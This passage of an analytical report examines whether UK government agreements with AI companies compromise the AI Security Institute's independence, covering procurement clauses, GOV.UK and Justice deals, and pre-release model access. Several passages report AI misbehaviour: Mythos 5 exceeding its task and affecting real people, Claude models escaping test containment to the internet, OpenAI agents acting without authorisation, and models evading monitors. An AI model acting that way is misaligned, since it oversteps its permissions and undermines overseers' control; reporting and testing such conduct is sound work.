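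Clifford resigned within days. He did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that Onwurah welcomed the decision but told the press that "important questions remain". Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six questions in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked what criteria the department had used, whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, and whether it would publish its assessment.

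McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah for the government on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. They assessed the conflict and agreed on precautions in August, including that he would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. So the department had decided that he could do both jobs, and he left only after the public objected. He was to remain as chair until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the precautions. McDonald also asked his officials to look for ways to handle conflicts better.

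Onwurah had asked whether a conflict could be too serious to manage by recusal. McDonald did not answer directly, though his ban on partnerships with Anthropic went further than recusal. Her question is even harder for a department. Hogarth could sell his shares and Clifford could leave his post, and someone without the interest could decide in place of either. A department that has made growth one of its main aims can't remove that interest in the same way, and its officials all work for the same minister, so it can only change who is responsible for what.

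The two men's cases show that officials take personal conflicts seriously enough to write detailed rules for them. Neither case is evidence that the institute has treated a company too leniently, because ARIA does not test AI models for the government and Hogarth's precautions were in place from the start.

### What the closing clauses protect

Each memorandum ends with a short statement on procurement. The wording in the UK government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI is "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". Cohere's omits "against", but the meaning is the same. The department remains free to buy from the company, from a competitor or not at all.

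The UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind, the last of the four, has a longer clause on procurement. It rules out any advantage or disadvantage in future competitions and records "no intent" on either side to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest "in relation to any future procurements".

The phrase "organisational conflict of interest" is standard in American procurement but does not appear in sections 81 to 83 of the British Act. Google may have suggested it, although there is no public evidence of who did. Its American meaning fits the rest of the document. If engineers on loan from Google DeepMind helped a department work out what it needed, and Google then bid to supply it, a competitor could complain of biased ground rules. If the engineers saw a department's unpublished plans, the competitor could complain of unequal access to information.

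The clause protects rival bidders but does not cover the independence of safety testing. Suppose the institute found Gemini's safeguards easy to break, and an official keen on Google's new laboratory asked it to delay publishing the result. The clause would not apply, because no procurement would be involved. If the department was also choosing between Gemini and another model at the time, the delay might help Google win the contract. The clause would then be relevant, but only because of the harm to the other bidder.

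The clause is also a weak promise, even to rivals, because "There is no intent" describes what the two sides intended when they signed. Neither would break the promise if a conflict arose by accident. The binding protection for bidders is in the Procurement Act, which would apply without the clause.

The three shorter versions do not mention conflicts. The department later chose Anthropic to help build the assistant for GOV.UK, and Anthropic described this as building on the memorandum. A rival might suspect that the early cooperation had given the company a head start. That alone would not be improper by American standards, since the 2025 proposal in the Federal Register distinguished an unfair advantage from the "natural advantage" a company gains through earlier government work. The agencies also wanted officials to rely on hard facts rather than innuendo, and the same caution is appropriate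 for claims about the institute.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument that the memoranda create a conflict for the institute goes as follows:

1. A bad assessment by the institute can cost a company something it values.
2. The department that signs the agreement wants the company's investment and services.
3. That department can influence the institute.
4. The institute needs the company's consent to test its models.
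5. Putting all these matters in one agreement strengthens the pressures.

The argument is that the institute has a reason to treat the company more gently than it should, but this does not mean that it has done so.

The premises describe two ways the testers could come under pressure. In one, the department presses the institute because it wants to please the company, which requires premises 2 and 3. In the other, the company threatens to stop sharing its models, which requires premise 4. Both also require premise 1, because a company with nothing to lose from a bad assessment would have no reason to apply pressure or be offended.

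Only premise 5 is about the memoranda. Without them, the government would still have been testing the models of companies whose money and products it wanted. Someone who accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth should object to how the government is organised rather than to the agreements.

### Whether a bad assessment can cost a company

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that the institute is not a regulator. A medicines agency can keep a drug off the market, so a manufacturer has a lot to gain if the agency is biased in its favour. The institute can't delay a model's release, so on this view it makes no decision that a conflict of interest could bias.

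But a body that only gives advice still makes many decisions that could favour a company. The institute's staff choose which models to test, how hard to try to break them, how to word the results, and whether and when to publish them. This is why the American rules on impaired objectivity are mainly about advice. Lewin-VHI had no authority to award the health-care contract. But GAO found in 1993 that the agency's own evaluators mostly adopted the firm's analysis without meaningful review, so anyone who influenced the firm could also influence the award.

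Other people also base decisions on the institute's results. Ministers cited its tests of Mythos when they warned businesses about cyber attacks. A department or a bank might decide against a model with weak safeguards. The institute's reports may also sway MPs who are considering whether to regulate AI companies. The fewer people outside the companies who can test a model properly before its release, the more all of these groups have to rely on the institute's findings.

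The objection does show that the stakes are lower. QualMed's subcontract was worth $183 million to the sister company, and a licence for a new drug can be worth far more. Nobody can put a similar figure on a paragraph in one of the institute's reports. A company has less reason to press for a favourable result when it can release the model whatever the result.

Many of the institute's findings probably do a company little harm or even help it. A company that learns of a fault privately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with dozens of vulnerabilities, gets free help and can fix the fault before a criminal finds it. Some alarming results are also good advertising. When ministers warn the public that a model is unusually good at hacking, they also tell customers that it is unusually capable.

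Unflattering public results are the most likely to hurt a company, for example a finding that testers easily got round a model's safeguards, or that the company released the model despite knowing about a serious fault. A comparison that put one company well behind its competitors could also reduce its sales. Premise 1 rests more on a plausible account of how such losses would happen than on recorded losses. It is reasonable to accept the premise for severe findings published by the institute, and to doubt it for routine faults that companies fix in private.

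### Whether the department can influence the institute

The institute was part of DSIT in 2025, so the department could sign on its behalf. Under the UK government's agreement with Anthropic, "DSIT and Anthropic" will continue the research through the company's partnership with the institute.

Ministers also decided what the institute should study. In the clearest public example, Kyle decided that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That was legitimate, since elected ministers are supposed to set a public body's priorities. But a minister who can remove a whole subject from testing has more power over what the public learns than one who can only ask for a change to a sentence.

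Diplomatic agreements also set the institute's aims. The White House's memorandum of understanding with the UK gives the institute and its American counterpart a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The same list includes promoting exports of American and British chips, data centres and AI models. The research planned under that mission is mostly technical, such as finding better ways to measure what models can do. Still, promoting innovation is an odd aim for an organisation whose job is to find faults in the products.

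The department also had some power over the institute's leadership. DSIT listed the institute's chair, Hogarth, among its own appointments, and its Permanent Secretary, the most senior civil servant, agreed the terms on which he managed his interests. His last listed term ran for just under a year, from December 2024 to December 2025. A chair on a short appointment may think about who will decide on the next one. There is no sign that this affected Hogarth, who had a career elsewhere to return to.

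Some facts weaken the argument that the roles conflict. The institute has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, so it does not leave all its dealings with companies to the department. Ministers also have a good reason not to interfere. They want the institute to increase public confidence in AI, and one leaked email asking testers to tone down a result could destroy that confidence. A compliant institute would therefore be of little use to the growth programme. However, ministers under pressure to save an investment do not always consider this, and they could also interfere by having a result withheld, which would be harder to leak than a rewrite.

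These are reasons to expect restraint, but premise 3 is about whether the department had power over the institute. The department could decide which subjects the institute worked on, and it appointed the institute's chair and signed agreements on its behalf. This establishes the premise for the period when the four memoranda were signed. It is less certain whether ministers or officials could also change an individual result, because the government has not published rules on who can see or comment on a draft evaluation.

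Since the July 2026 reorganisation, the premise has applied to the Cabinet Office. Its officials have a motive to protect a supplier of AI to public services, but less of a motive to protect an investor. Narayan is the exception, being also a minister in the department responsible for investment.

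## The government's commercial stake in the companies

The argument's second premise is that the department behind the memoranda wants the companies' investment and services. Ministers said in 2025 that they wanted both. How strong this motive is depends partly on what they have received since then, because a service the public already uses is harder to give up than one that has only been announced.

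By December 2026 the commercial side had produced less than the announcements suggested.

| Company | What followed | How it came about | Money or users | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GOV.UK Chat | "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" | Up to 2,000 people in the autumn 2025 test | Experimental tool in the GOV.UK app |
| Anthropic | GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers | Open competition, August to September 2025 | £0 | Pilot close to its end in March 2026 |
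| OpenAI | ChatGPT for the Ministry of Justice | Agreement with the ministry, October 2025 | About 2,500 staff | Under way in March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Stargate UK data centres | Private investment | 8,000 chips planned at first | On hold since April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Automated laboratory | Private investment | The company pays for all of it | Opening planned for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | "Gemini for Government" | No known award | None known | An offer to explore |
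| Cohere | Nothing traceable | – | – | – |

### How Anthropic came to work on GOV.UK

Anthropic works on two GOV.UK products. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the government's published guidance. The newer GOV.UK assistant, which the tender documents call a "companion", guides people through longer tasks such as finding a job and remembers earlier conversations.

The Government Digital Service, which builds the government's online services, began GOV.UK Chat before the memorandum. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the Service had tested OpenAI's models in earlier versions before moving to Anthropic's Claude (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). She said officials chose models for their performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards.

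According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of the tool from October 2025, the software searches about 100,000 pages of guidance for passages relevant to a user's question. Claude writes an answer from those passages, and a model checks it. The user then sees the answer with links to the original pages. The model runs inside the government's account with Amazon's cloud service. At that stage the government planned a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. By September 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) described Chat as an experimental tool available to the app's users.

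The department gave the type of procurement as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" but did not explain the term. The name suggests an arrangement with one company rather than a competition. It probably refers to the cooperation that began with the memorandum, under which Anthropic gave the Chat team advice and engineering support. Lloyd told the Lords that civil servants were developing Chat "entirely within the Government Digital Service". Her statement can still be true if Anthropic's engineers only advised, but anyone who heard it alone would not have known that they took part.

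The government held a competition for the assistant. On 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after the Anthropic memorandum, DSIT published *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice that invited possible suppliers to a webinar and set out three phases. In the first, already under way, DSIT had formed "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" to learn what their systems could do. A pilot would follow in 2025/26 and, if it succeeded, a national service in 2026/27. DSIT wanted companies that had built their own language models, and told consultancies and software integrators that the early work would not suit them unless they joined another bidder.

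The tender, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), opened on 18 August and closed on 12 September. Its estimated value was £0, which put it below the threshold for the full procurement rules. The contract was to run for a year from 1 October 2025, with a possible extension to April 2027. DSIT marked the work as particularly suitable for small businesses and charities, although few of them could build a frontier model or lend engineers for a year without payment. The trade body techUK acknowledged in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) that the unpaid terms would limit who took part. It pointed smaller firms to the paid contracts likely to follow, in areas such as security, data engineering and testing.

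Anthropic won, and announced the result in early 2026. It is therefore working unpaid on a public service, in return for experience of government systems, publicity and a good position if the department later buys a national version. According to techUK, the pilot had a "clear pathway to production deployment" and the finished service could reach more than 15 million people.

It is hard to tell how much the memorandum helped Anthropic win. Anthropic called the assistant one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the signing. The early partnerships may also have shown the company what the department wanted before rivals saw the tender. But OpenAI and Cohere had also signed memoranda by then, and the competition was open to companies without one. In March 2026 DSIT's public file on the procurement contained the two notices but no award notice, so it did not show who else had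 bid or why Anthropic had won.

The government would probably have built some kind of assistant without the memorandum. The AI Opportunities Action Plan had already recommended the approach the department followed, small trials followed by a national rollout, and officials had experience with OpenAI's models. The memorandum more plausibly affected which company's engineers were involved.

The assistant's future is uncertain. On 16 March 2026 Ian Murray, a minister in DSIT, told Parliament that the pilot would end soon and that officials would then evaluate it, including its accuracy and value to the public. He gave no figures when asked about its effects on user satisfaction and call centres. The September guidance for the GOV.UK app did not mention the assistant. Buying the national version would create a much larger commercial interest than the pilot did.

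### The Ministry of Justice and the missing trials

In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give about 2,500 of its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations. David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister and justice secretary, announced the agreement. It was closer to an ordinary purchase than the GOV.UK pilot was, because OpenAI sells the same product to private companies.

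The Ministry of Justice agreement fits the OpenAI memorandum, which had named justice as a possible area for joint work. But a ministry can buy office software without a memorandum, and OpenAI would have looked for government customers anyway. The ministry has no authority over the AI Security Institute, so an official there who wanted to protect the ChatGPT rollout would have to persuade another department to interfere with a test. This makes the deal a weaker source of pressure than one run by DSIT.

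In March 2026 the press reported that the OpenAI memorandum had led to no trials. The finding came from a freedom-of-information request by Valliance, a consultancy that sells AI services. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance asked DSIT what it was tackling first with OpenAI, how many projects had got past the experimental stage, and when the public would start to benefit. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* quotes DSIT's reply that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI".

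Valliance has a commercial interest in the subject. Its co-founder, Tarek Nseir, used the result to argue that Britain's problem was "delivery", which consultancies offer to improve. That does not make DSIT's answer less reliable, because the words are the department's own. But the answer covers only DSIT, and only trials under the memorandum, so it does not rule out other government use of OpenAI's products. The Ministry of Justice had by then been using them for months.

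The government has been inconsistent about whether to count that work. When an MP asked in the same month what the memoranda were meant to deliver, Narayan mentioned OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. In its reply to Valliance, however, DSIT did not count the work and so had nothing to report. Because the memorandum defines no projects, officials can include a deal when they want to show progress and leave it out when asked for a precise account.

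The absence of trials weakens the claim that DSIT had come to rely on OpenAI. But it might still have given ministers a reason to accommodate the company, because they had presented the partnership as important and it had produced little.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI's planned data centres, called Stargate UK, were by far the largest project linked to any of the four memoranda. OpenAI announced the project with NVIDIA and the data-centre company Nscale in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The partners planned to install 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and expand to 31,000 over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The Independent's *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment* (2026) placed the project in a new AI Growth Zone in north-east England, with sites including Cobalt Park, near Newcastle,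 and Blyth.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the Stargate UK data centre project. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). British conditions may not have been the only reason, as Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before an expected stock-market listing.

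Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, blamed the government. He accused Labour of courting headlines about big technology companies while neglecting British start-ups and the conditions that attract investment, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). DSIT replied that it was trying to create the right conditions for investment and was still working with OpenAI and other companies to increase Britain's computing capacity.

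Later reporting cast doubt on how far the plans had ever advanced. In July, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) described a Guardian investigation which found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. In October, DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reported that Nscale had lost the main tenant for another site. That project has no connection with the four memoranda, but the loss is a bad sign for a partner that OpenAI would need if it resumed work in the north-east.

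OpenAI described Stargate UK as following its memorandum with the government, and the Growth Zones clause made it natural for the two sides to discuss sites, but other causes were probably more important. OpenAI was already expanding its computing capacity worldwide under the Stargate name, and the state visit gave both governments a reason to have large investments ready to announce. Companies also did not need a memorandum to make promises on this scale. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* put the 2025 commitments by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA to British AI infrastructure at more than £31 billion in total, and Microsoft has no AI memorandum.

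A company can have more influence before it completes an investment than afterwards, because it can keep setting conditions for resuming a paused project but cannot easily move a data centre once it is built in Blyth. OpenAI set such conditions publicly. But the regulation it objected to concerned AI and copyright, according to The Next Web, and the institute controls neither copyright law nor electricity prices. There is no evidence that OpenAI mentioned the institute's tests when it discussed the project with ministers.

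The pause also suggests a limit to what ministers would do for OpenAI. They wanted the data centres badly enough to make them part of a state visit, yet they had not changed copyright rules or energy prices enough to keep the project going. If they would not meet the company's stated conditions, they are less likely to have risked a scandal by suppressing a test result for its benefit. But delaying a report costs nothing and may never come to light, unlike those concessions, which would have been expensive and public.

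### Google DeepMind and Cohere

Google DeepMind's automated laboratory gives ministers a success to announce. Because the company pays for the laboratory and runs it alone, the project creates little direct dependence, and the company would probably have built it without a memorandum. But the government's help with practical obstacles might have made Britain more attractive than another country. The company planned to open the laboratory in 2026, but it is unclear whether it kept to that date.

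"Gemini for Government" could become a much more direct commercial interest, since Google would be selling its AI to departments. No contract under that name appears to have followed the memorandum by December 2026. Google was already a supplier when it signed the memorandum, as the GOV.UK Chat team was using its data-analysis service, BigQuery. A sale of Gemini would therefore extend an existing relationship. Google's £5 billion investment in Britain gives ministers a larger reason to value the company's goodwill than anything in the memorandum does.

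No British contract, pilot or investment is publicly traceable to Cohere's memorandum. The model access it promised to research fellows may have been provided without any announcement, but that would mainly benefit researchers and give the department little to protect. Premise 2 is therefore weak for Cohere, unless ministers' hopes for more count as a stake.

### Dependence and secrecy

Some critics worried about the government's reliance on these companies before most of the deals existed. In June 2025 the government was introducing Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. One critic quoted in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* argued that ministers could not regulate AI companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings as rapidly as possible". He also wanted the government to keep public records of the tools' mistakes. The institute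 is not a regulator, but the same worry applies to testing if a department depends too heavily on its software to accept a finding that the software is unsafe.

After OpenAI signed its memorandum in July 2025, critics mainly complained about secrecy. DSIT said the company would get no government datasets, which addressed only the narrowest part of Onwurah's call for transparency. This assurance did not cover what projects the two sides had in mind or how the government would avoid relying on one supplier.

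Since then, DSIT has disclosed much more about how GOV.UK Chat works than about its dealings with the companies. In its entry for the chatbot, it names the exact version of Claude and states that the system keeps users' questions for 12 months. But it has published little about why Anthropic's engineers were there, and it did not explain the "Joint Innovation Vehicle". It took a freedom-of-information request to establish that there had been no OpenAI trials.

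The government has some good answers to concerns about dependence. The Chat team has already switched from one company's models to another's. Anthropic's engineers are working with civil servants on the assistant so that the government can later maintain it on its own. Lloyd also said that officials were still talking to British AI developers.

Switching between suppliers does not help much if all of them are American. The Commons science committee made this point in July 2026, after the United States restricted access to Anthropic's latest models and later to OpenAI's. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technology that its economy and security require. Moving GOV.UK Chat from Claude back to ChatGPT would protect the service from a dispute with Anthropic but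 not from a US government decision to restrict access. The UK government had already announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, covering chips and computing power. The plan might reduce the problem over several years, but a country needs more than chips to have its own frontier model.

Dependence of this kind is a problem even if it doesn't affect the institute. It is relevant to the conflict-of-interest argument only if a service is hard to replace and a bad test result might force the government to withdraw it. None of the known deals had clearly created that situation by December 2026. GOV.UK Chat was still experimental, people could find the same guidance by searching the website, and the Ministry of Justice could go back to working without ChatGPT.

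### Whether customers want to know about faults

A defender of the memoranda can accept that the government wants these products but deny that this creates a bias. On this view, buying from Anthropic makes the government a more demanding examiner of Anthropic's models, because customers benefit from knowing what is wrong with the things they buy. A department that offers the public a chatbot will get the blame if the chatbot gives dangerous advice, so it has a strong reason to want strict tests.

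GOV.UK Chat is good evidence for this. Before its public test, the Chat team, whose officials were responsible for adoption, asked for security tests and worked with the institute on jailbreaking, which means getting an AI system to do something outside its intended use. Both the institute and a separate security check found that the tool was resilient overall but that nobody could guarantee every attack would fail. The team included that warning in its public record.

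But the argument applies to only some of the institute's work. The Chat team needs to know whether its tool gives wrong answers about tax or can be tricked into offensive replies. It has little use for a finding that Claude could help an expert to make a biological weapon, or that a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The institute was set up to study these dangers. Most of them fall on the public rather than on the department using the product, so the department's self-interest as a customer will not ensure that anyone looks for them.

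Even a conscientious department may want to know about a weakness in a model it uses without wanting that weakness published. It can ask the supplier privately for a fix and keep using the model. Publication brings questions from MPs and journalists, and may help attackers if the weakness is still there. But other users of the same model, such as banks and hospitals, would benefit from a public report.

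The objection is weakest for the ministers who announced the deals. They do not use the chatbot or handle complaints about it, and they gain from a successful launch well before anyone can judge the service. A severe finding at that point would embarrass them, and its benefits might go to a successor. Changes of minister have reduced this problem somewhat. Kyle and Kendall, who agreed the memoranda, are no longer responsible for the institute, and a new minister can more easily blame a bad deal on a predecessor. Narayan cannot do that as easily, because he defended the partnerships in Parliament in 2025 and 2026 and is still the AI minister.

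Premise 2 therefore holds, but the motive is stronger for some companies than for others. It is strongest for OpenAI's unbuilt data centres and a possible national contract with Anthropic, which ministers still have reason to want. Ministers have less to protect in the work already done, since most of it is small, free or easy to replace.

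## The institute's dependence on voluntary access

The fourth premise is that the institute needs a company's consent to test its models. This is clearly true of models not yet on sale, because the institute has no legal power to demand access to them. It is less clear how much the institute would lose if a company refused, or whether any company has refused in order to punish it for a bad result. In September 2026, about a year and a half after signing its memorandum, Anthropic released a powerful model without first giving it to the institute.

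### What companies give the testers

The most basic form of access is use of a model before its release. The leading American models run on computers controlled by the companies that develop them, so outsiders can use a model before release only with the company's permission. Early access matters because the company can still change the model and its safeguards at that stage. After release, the institute can usually buy access like any other customer and still find faults, but by then criminals can look for the same faults.

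Testers also need versions with the safeguards removed, which requires the company's cooperation. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others, so a tester who asks the ordinary product to break into a computer network may learn only that it refuses. In 2026, the institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

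Technical information makes the testing faster and more thorough. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, summarised what Anthropic had said a year earlier about its work with government researchers. The researchers received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and classifier data while looking for ways around the safeguards. A company has good reason to be careful with such material, since it would help a rival or an attacker as much as a tester.

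The company's staff also have to spend time setting up accounts, explaining odd results and deciding with the testers whether a strange answer is a fault in the model or in the test. Written terms can set a delivery date for a model much more easily than they can secure this kind of help.

The institute will probably need more access over time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more as models become more sophisticated. The institute does not have to ask for access to open-weight models, because anyone can download them. It can run them on its own computers and try to strip out their safeguards.

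### Earlier gaps in access

Leading AI companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should help test new models before release. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models to test them. It asked the government to name any developer that had refused and to give the company's reasons.

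The MPs relied on suggestions rather than a list of refusals, so their report is better evidence that there were gaps than of how many there were or who was responsible. The institute had difficulty getting models before any of the four memoranda existed, so they cannot have caused it. A minister could reasonably have hoped that closer relations with the companies would reduce the difficulty.

Access to models improved. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described giving models to American and British government researchers, CyberScoop reported. But this work had begun about a year earlier, before either company signed a memorandum.

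### The agreements behind the access

The memoranda contain very little about access, but those with Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to an existing partnership with the institute. Any detailed terms on access to models must be in other documents or informal understandings.

The institute's arrangements with Google DeepMind are the best known publicly. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for the company that it had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. That work began two years before Kendall and Hassabis signed the memorandum. The company's separate research memorandum with the institute broadened the work from testing to more basic research, such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI might affect jobs.

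According to the company's summary of the research memorandum, the partners will share "proprietary models, data and ideas". The AI Security Institute mentioned shared access to data and ideas but not to models. The institute was already testing the company's models, and the difference may be only in wording, but it leaves some doubt about whether the memorandum promises access to them.

Both organisations also expect to publish research together. The institute's researchers would then be writing papers with staff of a company whose models their colleagues test, which gives the institute something else to lose if relations go bad. Neither announcement specifies how long before a release the institute receives a model, who may see draft results, or what happens when the company disputes them. Readers could judge the testers' independence better from those terms than from anything in the four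 memoranda.

Some access evidently comes with confidentiality. In a December 2026 study of how easily monitors can catch misbehaving AI, the institute identified the newest model it had tested only by a code name, DERWENT. It did not disclose the model's developer, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Hiding the name may have been a condition of getting the model early. This is reasonable in a study of general trends, but it prevents readers from finding out which company's model did badly.

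### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The US government had been tightening its control over new American models since June 2026. That month it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also used an executive order to ask AI companies for early access to test their models. The order described this access as voluntary, but by July it was becoming more like a check that new models had to pass, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The institute was still able to test Mythos 5 during this period.

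On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 lets approved users do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable 5.1 blocks. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. It wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and foreign partners "as quickly as possible".

About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had given comparable American bodies access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no major model had previously been kept from the institute before launch. That is hard to reconcile with what MPs heard in 2024. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK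 safety testing body*, claims only that Anthropic had never before left the institute out, which is more likely to be right.

The institute could presumably still have examined Fable 5.1 as a customer, but it would have lost the ability to test the model before launch and without its safeguards, which is what makes its access valuable.

Ministers did not criticise Anthropic in public. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Officials also pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. There was more alarm in private, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would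 get to review frontier models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

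The number of models the institute missed is less certain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. By Kelly's account, Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model.

The White House had asked the companies for the first review, not for Britain's permanent exclusion. But if the American review ends just before a launch, the institute has no time to do its own testing first. The request is also in tension with the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, in which the two governments recognised each other as "most trusted security and defense partners".

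On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), also citing the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister.

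Events soon confirmed the report. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, after the institute had tested a version of it with the safeguards off. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on this pre-release testing. The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. If Kelly is right about Opus 5.5, that launch pointed to a policy, but the later launch of Mythos 5.2 pointed to an exception.

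### Whether Anthropic was punishing the institute

The timing looks suspicious, because a company that wanted to punish a tester might act in much the same way. On 4 August the institute published a report on a test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people. Anthropic then paused some outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities, as Ticong noted. Four weeks after the report, it released the next version without giving the institute access.

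The American request better explains why the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have the model either. It had only begun testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, so it had had little time to produce a bad result that might offend Anthropic. The institute had caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions too, yet OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

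There is also an innocent explanation for the pause. A model had just reached real people during a test in which the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic also reviewed four other incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed. It would be reasonable to tighten containment before running more tests of that kind.

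Anthropic and the institute also continued to work together on the incident, and each published an investigation of it on 23 October. For the institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the original test and studied the model's reasoning in them. Their conclusions were unwelcome to Anthropic, but it still let them test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

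The American explanation has gaps, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. The company neither gave a reason for leaving the institute out nor linked the decision to the test results, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The institute was able to test Mythos 5, which had also been limited to selected American organisations, so something must have changed over the summer. Butcher wrote that the White House order had prompted Anthropic's decision, but he dated the order to September, which would leave almost no time before a launch on 1 September. The American official's description of a standing policy suggests that the companies knew of it earlier.

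Anthropic most likely left the institute out of the launch because it was following its own government's wishes, though this is an inference from incomplete reporting. The episode shows that a company can exclude the institute from a major launch without breaking any rule, but it does not show a company punishing the institute for a bad result.

Anthropic did not clearly break its memorandum, since it continued the research collaboration as agreed. Even a firm promise to hand over every model might not have helped, because the company would have had to choose between a voluntary agreement with Britain and a request from the government that had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

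### What "priority technical access" is worth

Google DeepMind promised the institute priority access but did not define whom it would have priority over. This could include customers and other outside testers, such as Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, which Isaac and Larter named among the company's partners. Priority over these groups would be easy for the company to give. Priority over the US government would help Britain far more, but Google is an American company and is very unlikely to have meant that. If the White House had made the same request of Google, the company could have let American officials go first, given the institute the model next, and still claimed to have kept its promise.

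The institute also cannot enforce the clause, because the memorandum is not binding and contains no complaints procedure. Ministers could protest in private or in public. But the procurement clause rules out disadvantaging Google as well as favouring it, so they could not properly use the most obvious means of pressing Google to keep its word, which is to threaten its chances of winning government contracts.

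It is unclear whether the institute has ever relied on the clause. A new test of a Gemini model would not show that it had, because the institute was testing the company's models long before the memorandum. Earlier access than it had to previous models, or access to a less restricted version, would be better evidence.

Reports also differ on whether the American restrictions affected Google. The original story named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. If he is right, Google DeepMind's access clause, the strongest in any of the memoranda, did not protect the institute's access the first time it was needed, about nine months after the signing.

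### How much pressure a company can apply

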